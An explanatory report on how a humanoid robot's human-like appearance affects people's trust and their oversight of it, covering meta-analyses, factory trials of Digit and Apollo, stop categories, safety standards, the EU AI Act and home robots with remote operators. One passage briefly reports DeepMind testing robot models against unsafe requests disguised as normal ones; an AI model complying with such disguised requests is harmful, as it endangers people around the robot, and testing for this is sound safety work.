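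In one comparison, however, appearance had a stronger effect when the agent was a servant than when it was a collaborator, and a robot under supervision is arguably closer to a servant. But the servant studies may also have been the ones that used chatbots or remote participants, so this result doesn't establish that being a servant makes a humanoid's appearance more persuasive.

### Pictures and physical robots

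Many of the experiments in these analyses used photographs or videos because physical robots are expensive. Whether their results apply to a factory depends partly on whether people respond to a picture as they would to the machine. Esterwood and colleagues report that a later analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that a robot's physical presence led to higher scores on objective measures, such as what people did, but not on subjective ones, such as questionnaires.

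Esterwood and colleagues then ran their own analysis, using only studies that compared a physically present robot with a similar one on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how strongly people felt they were with a social being, or how engaged people were. They concluded that robots on screens are a viable alternative to physical ones for research.

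That conclusion goes further than the results allow, at least for behaviour. Only the engagement studies had enough objective measures to analyse, such as gaze and the time people spent with the robot. Their five results gave an average r of −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.26; I² = 88%). The interval includes both no difference and a very large one, so the analysis can't rule out the difference that Roesler and colleagues found.

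The evidence is better on how human a robot seems, with an average r of −0.01 and an interval of only −0.18 to 0.15. A picture is probably good enough for asking people whether a robot looks human, which is in effect what Kopecka and Such did when they asked what explanations people expected. It is a riskier substitute for a real robot in research on how soon someone will stop a 66 kg machine.

### Likeable robots and eerie ones

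Roesler and colleagues left out studies of eerie, near-human robots, so their average doesn't cover robots that look almost like a person. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the likeness is nearly perfect and people start to feel uneasy. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley.

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 49 studies to look for the uncanny valley, a predicted dip in how much people like robots that seem almost human. The 3,556 participants had rated real robots or pictures and videos of them. Likeability rose with how human people found the robot, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale. How human a robot seemed explained only about 5% of the differences in likeability.

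Mara and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject the uncanny valley, because hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough to test it. Average ratings of humanlikeness ranged from 1.20 to 4.14 out of 5, and half were below 2.61. A third of the ratings were of the NAO robot. The samples were also small, with a median of 21 people, and about four in five consisted mainly of students or university staff.

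By contrast, a meta-analysis of 72 studies by Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman found a large uncanny valley effect (g = 1.01, where g is d corrected for small samples). The two results are compatible because they cover different material. Diel and colleagues included virtual characters and many techniques for creating images, while Mara and colleagues excluded drawings, avatars and images that blend a robot's face with a person's. There is good evidence that people can find near-human images eerie, but much less evidence about real robots.

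People might oversee an eerie robot better if unease makes them trust it less and check it more. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust, 41 of which tested whether the two were linked. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on other factors, and 10 found none. Ten studies appear in both of the first two groups. The review counted studies rather than conducting a meta-analysis, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The reviewers also accepted each study's own interpretation of its results.

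The strongest evidence for a direct effect comes from an experiment by Mathur and Reichling (2016), in which people decided how much virtual money to entrust to robots after seeing their faces. They entrusted less to robots whose faces fell in the uncanny valley. The effect seems to depend on the robot's job and may fade. In a survey of 505 people, trust in a near-human robot fell less when the researchers presented it as a tutor than as a hotel clerk. Paetzel and Castellano (2019) gave a robot head an unsettling face, and people felt less uneasy once it had introduced itself.

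No one yet knows whether eeriness makes people check a robot more. Of the 53 studies Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 46 relied entirely on what people reported. The other seven measured behaviour, but five of them used pictures or imagined situations. The remaining two had people play games with a robot, but measured how competent it seemed. None of the studies measured trust through behaviour in a live encounter.

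Only some humanoids raise concerns about eeriness. Most factory humanoids have a blank visor or a plainly mechanical face and are far from the uncanny valley. The findings on eeriness matter more for a home robot with silicone skin.

### Where ratings and behaviour disagree

The pooled ratings suggest that human-like robots gain a good deal of trust, but the experiments on behaviour mostly don't show people relying on them more. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, people deferred to a drone adviser about equally often whatever it looked like. In Carter and colleagues' study, a picture of a humanoid made almost no difference to how well people used advice. A human-like design made the industrial robot Sawyer seem less reliable. According to TU Berlin, Roesler and her co-authors undertook the 2021 analysis partly because some of their own experiments were "in stark contrast to the current state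 of research in social robotics".

Some of this conflict disappears with a fairer comparison. The confidence interval for the effect of Chip's human-like cover on reliance, about −0.1 to 0.5, excludes 0.73 but includes the effect of about 0.2 that Xu and colleagues found for appearance on trust. A humanoid body may have a small effect on both trust and reliance that experiments of this size usually miss.

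People also don't always act on the trust they report. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people reported more trust in an adviser when it seemed more human, but decided whether to follow its advice based on the quality of that advice. If supervisors behave the same way, they could report more trust in a humanoid without checking it any less. However, the participants could judge the advice, while a supervisor can't always judge how well a robot has grasped an object. When she can't, her general trust in the robot may have more influence on how closely she checks it.

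The difference in settings also matters. A pleasant companion robot that remembers a patient's name may deserve a higher rating, because friendliness is part of its job. But a worker on an assembly line can't judge from a robot's friendliness whether it has tightened a screw.

Reviews can also confuse feelings with behaviour. Hinds and colleagues found that people felt less responsible alongside the human-like robot, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that people trusted it more. But felt responsibility was almost unrelated to reliance in that experiment.

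A meta-analysis of oversight would need hit rates and false alarm rates for a humanoid and a plain machine doing the same work, and very few experiments report both. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of faults that people catch would take roughly 290 faults per robot, so ten laboratories could each stage about 30 per robot. They would have to agree on the task and the faults in advance, because if their results varied enough to give an I² of 88%, the combined result would be almost as hard to apply as existing pooled results.

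## How humanoids are supervised in factories and homes

In late 2026, a humanoid in a factory usually works behind barriers that keep people out while it moves. A safety controller can stop it, and its supervisors check its output and respond to alarms. Because they hardly look at the robot itself, its human-like body is unlikely to mislead them. But makers now want to remove the barriers, and some are selling humanoids to households, where whoever is at home supervises the robot.

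*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a lower forecast of just over 50,000.

### Digit behind its barriers

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot about 175 cm tall that carries bins and boxes. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digits work at nine customer sites and have run for more than 65,000 hours. The customers include the logistics company GXO, a Toyota plant in Canada and the bearing maker Schaeffler. Agility told eWeek, for *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, that one Digit at Schaeffler's South Carolina factory loads machine parts into an industrial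 washer faster than the washer can clean them.

Until now, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has had to work behind physical barriers. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) describes how customers' operators use a cloud platform called Arc to map the work area, schedule jobs and track them. The robot has warning lights, an emergency stop button and a separate safety controller. Agility Robotics also lists a wireless handheld control with its own emergency stop, so a supervisor can stop the robot without having to reach it.

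Much of the information this supervisor sees is numerical. At a trade show in 2025, the Arc screen showed Digit moving 66 totes (plastic bins) an hour, with what Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, called "a cycle success rate between 98% and 100% availability". That phrase mixes success rate with availability, which is the share of time a machine is ready to work. A robot can be available all day while putting totes in the wrong place. If 98% is the share of totes that Digit moves correctly, it makes a mistake about every 45 minutes.

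Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass. At the pace of the demonstration, 150 Digit robots would move 9,900 totes an hour. At a 99.9% success rate, they would still make about ten mistakes an hour, scattered around the building. Nobody could find those by watching the robots, so the supervisor would depend on alarms. A human-like body can't distract someone reading a list of alarms, but it could still matter for faults that trigger no alarm, because a passing worker may be the only check on those.

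### Forty failures in a thousand

Mercedes-Benz has tried Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in a sorted container. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER model kept track of the overall job, and its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model moved the arms and hands. DeepMind reported a success rate of 96%.

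If that figure counts single picks, the robot fails on 40 of every 1,000. Only about 66% of ten-bracket kits would then be error-free (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), so someone would have to correct about one kit in three. If it counts whole kits of ten, the robot fails on only about 4 picks in 1,000. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts either, which greatly affects how precise the figure is. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for failures would run from about 11 to 135 per 1,000. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from 30 to 54.

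The success rate also doesn't separate failures that interrupt the work from failures that look like finished work. A robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again delays the line by a few seconds, but a wrong bracket in the right compartment could end up in a car. The supervisor needs to know how often the second kind happens, and it could account for anything from almost none of the 40 failures to almost all of them.

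She also can't assume the figure holds for other jobs. In 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the same control model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%.

Forty failures in 1,000 would be frequent enough to keep a supervisor alert. Her job gets harder as the robot improves, because she then checks thousands of correct picks for each wrong one. Even a low failure rate can mean many failures. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot with 99% reliability and 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes daily.

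### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An industrial arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safe when it loses power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a humanoid is different because it needs power to keep its balance. The IEEE's study group on humanoids told MIT Technology Review that physical stability was its main safety concern.

A rough calculation shows how little time a bystander has. Treat the robot as a rigid pole whose mass sits at a height h above the ankles. Without power, a small lean θ₀ grows as

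θ(t) ≈ θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 m, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about one second. A robot whose knees go limp would crumple instead, probably at least as fast. If the centre of mass of a 66 kg humanoid drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 520 joules, as much as a 26 kg sack dropped from two metres. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

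Engineers therefore distinguish between three kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop removes power at once. A Category 1 stop, which Digit has, keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then removes it. To slow down safely, a legged robot also has to reach a posture it can hold without power. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on so the robot can keep balancing, but a software failure could still make it fall.

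Automatic stops have to allow for the extra time a legged robot takes to sit down. Engineers calculate how far away a person must be when the robot starts to react, and commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If a fixed arm detects her in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.3, she covers 0.8 metres before it stops. If a legged robot detects her just as quickly but needs 1.5 seconds to sit down, she covers 2.7 metres, and the engineers have to add the distance the robot itself travels. A legged robot in a busy aisle will therefore either stop often or need a faster way to become safe.

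Legs could also make a supervisor slower to press the stop button. In the earlier calculation, a missed fault was 19 times as bad as a needless stop, so she would press the button once she thought the chance of a fault was above 5%. If she thinks that a stop may topple the robot, and that this makes a needless stop four times as bad, her threshold rises to 17% (4/23). Nobody has measured this effect, but it would not depend on how human the robot looks. Researchers who compared a walking humanoid with a wheeled machine could easily mistake it for an effect of human likeness.

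### A crouch that looks like fear

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. No earlier humanoid had met this standard. Wise told Tech Briefs in 2025 that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with people without handling the same objects. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI software to detect people, and can move out of the way, stop or sit down. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. In *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, Koetsier (2026) expects it to ship in 2027.

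Journalists immediately described the seated position in human terms. Pearl (2026) wrote in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that it looked like "a display of deep respect for humanity", even if it might not be one. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot "cowers in apparent fear". These reports roughly match Phillips and de Visser's example of a robot that backs away, which one observer takes for fright and another for politeness.

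Both writers were at least partly joking, and neither was supervising a robot. A more practical explanation for the posture is that a robot that is already low has less far to fall. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

A worker who thinks the robot crouches because it is timid or respectful may assume that it always gives way. But it can only respond to a person its sensors have detected, and a stack of pallets might hide her. The crouch could also help her, since it is easy to see from a distance and shows that the robot has detected someone. Whether it makes her safer depends on how often the robot fails to crouch when it should, and on whether her employer tells her how often that happens. Agility and its partner FORT Robotics plan to extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors, which might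 help it detect workers behind pallets, and to give a human manager a handheld stop control.

### Standards and the law

Most safety standards for robots assume a machine that can't fall over. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and now includes the requirements for robots that work with people (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). A separate standard is being developed for self-balancing robots, and other standards cover service robots in homes.

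| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | industrial robots | in force, revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | self-balancing robots in industry | committee draft |
| ISO 13482 | service robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition in force, final draft of the new one awaiting approval |
| IEC 63682 | household robots | draft for comment |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, applies only in workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote operator steers at all times. It covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. That might include a worker stepping closer because a robot looks submissive, although the published summary doesn't mention appearance.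 A second part will cover how companies install the robots.

Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta, a robot component supplier that is helping to draft it. A factory that removes its barriers in 2027 will therefore probably do so before the standard for its robots exists. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* also lists the standard as a planned European one. In the United States, industry groups are writing a technical report on the same kind of robot. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* notes that regulations still differ from market to market.

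For homes, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. The update covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses. But IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the update sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement, which the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee regards as a serious gap. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a British draft of another standard for household robots.

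The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing oversight directly. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. For a legged robot, this presumably means that pressing the stop button must not make it fall on someone. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The article doesn't mention how human a machine looks.

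Article 14 won't apply to every humanoid. AI inside machinery counts as high-risk mainly when it performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the machine. The software that makes Digit 5 crouch may qualify, while the software that picks out a bracket may not. The Act originally gave makers of products such as machinery until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to as late as August 2028. So as of December 2026, no maker of factory humanoids has to comply with Article 14 under the machinery rule.

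The EU AI Act will require employers who use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It puts no such duty on people who use AI privately at home.

Research has the same gap as the standards. Of the 121 studies Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, most concerned physical safety, and fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

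### NEO, Figure 03 and the person at the other end

1X opened orders for its $20,000 home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. NEO is about 168 cm tall and weighs about 30 kg, less than half the average for humanoids. It has a soft covering. Prather and Keller found only one other maker, Clone, that didn't cover its humanoids in hard metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

At launch, 1X advertised that NEO could do simple things by itself, such as opening a door, fetching an object or switching off the lights. For chores it hadn't learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would see through its cameras and guide it. The company told buyers that nobody could connect without the owner's approval, and that owners could mark areas as off limits and blur people in the picture. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, an operator controlled everything she saw it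 do. The share of work NEO does alone has probably grown since then.

Figure, a Californian rival, announced its Figure 03 robot for homes and businesses in the same month. The company built it around a learned control model called Helix, aiming for it to do housework without a remote operator. If that succeeds, the owner will be the only person watching for mistakes.

Remote operation splits oversight between two people. The operator knows what the robot is trying to do but sees only what its cameras show, so she may miss a child behind it. The owner can see the child but may not know what the robot is about to do. The owner needs to be able to stop an arm in mid-reach as well as refuse a connection.

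An operator also makes it harder to judge what the robot can do alone. Suppose the robot takes a mug off its hook 98% of the time with an operator and 75% of the time without one. If an operator is connected for half of the attempts, the owner sees a success rate of 86.5%. She will expect the robot to fail about one time in seven when nobody is connected, but it will fail one time in four. She can't tell by looking which attempts had an operator, because the operator and the control model move the same body. They also fail in different ways, since the operator makes human mistakes, while the control model might close the hand on nothing and carry on.

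Crowell and colleagues found that students described a robot differently when they thought a person controlled it, so owners might respond to a clear sign that an operator is connected. A maker could also report the two success rates separately in the robot's app. Neither measure requires changing the robot's body, and a non-humanoid machine with remote operators would need both just as much.

### Supervisors without training

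A worker who oversees a Digit sees the same job hundreds of times in a shift. If the robot fails on 2% of totes, she will probably see a failure in her first hour, and she will soon know what one looks like. The owner of a home robot gets far less practice. If the robot loads the dishwasher once a day and succeeds 95% of the time, she has a 70% chance of seeing no failure in the first week (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). It could therefore take her months of experience to correct a false impression she got from the robot's looks.

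A factory also stays much the same from day to day. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit describes homes as full of children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the systems they need to learn from unexpected failures. A polished demonstration shows an owner only what a robot can do under good conditions. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described humanoids as still far from ready for the home.

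Children can't reasonably be expected to supervise a robot, since younger ones tend to go along with it even when it is wrong. They might also see a robot that crouches when someone comes near as an invitation to play. A home robot therefore has to be safe around a child who does the wrong thing, whatever the adult owner has learned about it.

A frail care home resident may see that something is wrong but be unable to get out of the way or reach a button. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee, make beds and run baths while the staff spend their time with the residents. The plan saves labour only if the staff don't have to watch the robots, so the resident is often the only person who can notice a fault. If she asks for a "nice and toasty" bath, a valve that limits the tap's temperature will protect her better than her own alertness.

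### Accidents and a lawsuit

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He claimed that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also described a malfunction in which a robot cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure rejected his account and said it fired him for poor performance. The allegations concern the robots' force and the company's safety decisions, and don't suggest that anyone misjudged a robot because it looked human.

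Earlier that year, news organisations reported on a video of a humanoid lurching towards spectators at a festival in China before staff pulled it away. Robots without humanoid bodies have caused much worse accidents. In South Korea in 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a plant that handled vegetables, reportedly because it didn't distinguish him from a box.

None of these reports ties the event to a human-like appearance. That is weak evidence that appearance is harmless, because investigators would normally ask about guards, sensors and stop buttons, not about what a bystander expected the robot to do. They could also ask about those expectations, since an answer such as "I thought it had seen me" would describe the kind of error that a head with eyes might cause.

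People have also had little exposure to humanoids so far. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, about 60 times the highest forecast for humanoid shipments in 2026. Even if there had been no serious injuries in Digit's 65,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 21,700 hours, or one in 11 years of full-time work. Barriers also kept people away from the robot for most of that time, so the record provides little evidence about what happens when people work next to it.

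### Choices for makers and employers

The table labels each measure that a maker or employer might take as "tested" if it rests on experiments with people, "inferred" if it only follows from such experiments, and "untested" if it has no direct evidence.

| Measure | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leave off a decorative face | tested for attention, inferred for missed faults | human features on an industrial arm drew people's gaze from the task |
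| Show the robot's next action | tested | people predicted movements or stopped faults sooner |
| Practise with baffling faults | inferred | knowledge of the task improved detection in an on-screen experiment |
| Rotate the people who check | untested | people check less as a robot keeps succeeding |
| Plant known faults | untested with humanoids | gives checkers faults to find and employers a hit rate |
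| Check results automatically | inferred | doesn't depend on anyone's attention |

A maker loses little by leaving the face off a factory robot. Digit "smiles" and waves, according to The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (2025), which may please visitors but doesn't help anyone see whether a tote is in the right place. The choice is harder in a care home, because survey participants rated a human-like design more favourably there, and a resident may refuse help from a machine that frightens her. If a maker does add a face, the safest design is one whose eyes move only to show what the robot will do next.

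Arrows worked almost as well as eyes for this purpose, so a light on the wrist or a mark projected on the floor might work too. The employer has to explain whichever signal the robot uses, as the experiments with Sawyer showed. Supervisors also need to see examples of wrong signals, because a supervisor who has seen only correct ones has no reason to check them.

Training should include baffling faults such as the empty grasp. An employer could show trainees short video clips of these faults, mixed with clips of correct actions, and count the hits and false alarms. The correct actions matter as much as the faults, because people can also mistake a robot's normal movements for errors. Nobody has yet tested whether this practice helps people oversee a humanoid, though a test would be inexpensive.

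Rotating the checkers helps if they slacken because they are tired. It doesn't help if they check less because they know the robot hardly ever fails, since the next person on the rota knows that too. Planting faults deals with both causes. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. A factory could put a wrong bracket in one kit in every few hundred, tell the checkers it does this, and remove the bracket later if nobody finds it.

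Measures that don't depend on a supervisor's vigilance have the largest potential effect. The Mercedes trial had 40 failures per 1,000 picks, and some invented percentages can illustrate the effect of adding a scale under the container. If a supervisor catches 80% of the failures with a plain machine and 70% with a humanoid, she misses eight with the plain machine and 12 with the humanoid. If the scale catches 90% of the failures before she sees them, and she does as well as before on the remaining four, she misses 0.8 with the plain machine and 1.2 with the humanoid. The scale reduces the difference between the two robots from four missed failures per 1,000 picks to 0.4. She may pay less attention once the scale catches most failures, but an employer who worries about a robot's looks might still do better to spend the money on a scale.

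The control software can also do some of the checking. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that can verify whether a step has succeeded and suggest corrections. In a test of identifying when something happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time. Such a check is most useful when it relies on evidence that the control model does not use. If both rely on the same camera and it is out of place, they may miss the same fault, but a scale would not be affected.

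Software can also refuse bad instructions, which matters in a home where anyone may speak to the robot. DeepMind tested this with several hundred unsafe requests disguised as normal ones. Its general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, and the older Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. The Argon result doesn't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes.

An automatic stop is better for collisions and falls than one triggered by a person, since nobody can react to a toppling robot in time. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, keeps its humanoid's safety controls separate from the AI and covers the robot in a skin that senses contact, pressure and nearby objects. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027. Automatic stops protect people from the robot's body but don't detect a wrong bracket, so they don't replace the other measures.

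### The case for the human form

Besides stairs and tools made for people, the main argument for the human form is reach. According to Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots*, a warehouse needs a machine that fits into narrow aisles, lifts 25 kg, and reaches from the floor to more than six feet. A robot with a narrow base has to balance actively, much as a person does, to lift a heavy box that high without tipping over.

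Google suggests that wheels work best indoors and that a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. A factory with flat floors could therefore use a wheeled robot with two arms and a humanoid's reach, and avoid most of the danger of falls.

If the readability account is right, a human-like body also makes supervision easier, because people have spent their lives predicting where an arm will go from how the shoulder turns. Experiments have tested this mainly with eyes and heads, so the claim about whole bodies is still an inference.

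The useful parts of the human form are mostly the arms, the hands, the height and sometimes the legs. The evidence of distracting people is strongest for the face, which does no physical work. A maker can leave out the face and keep the useful parts, and an employer can ask for that when ordering.
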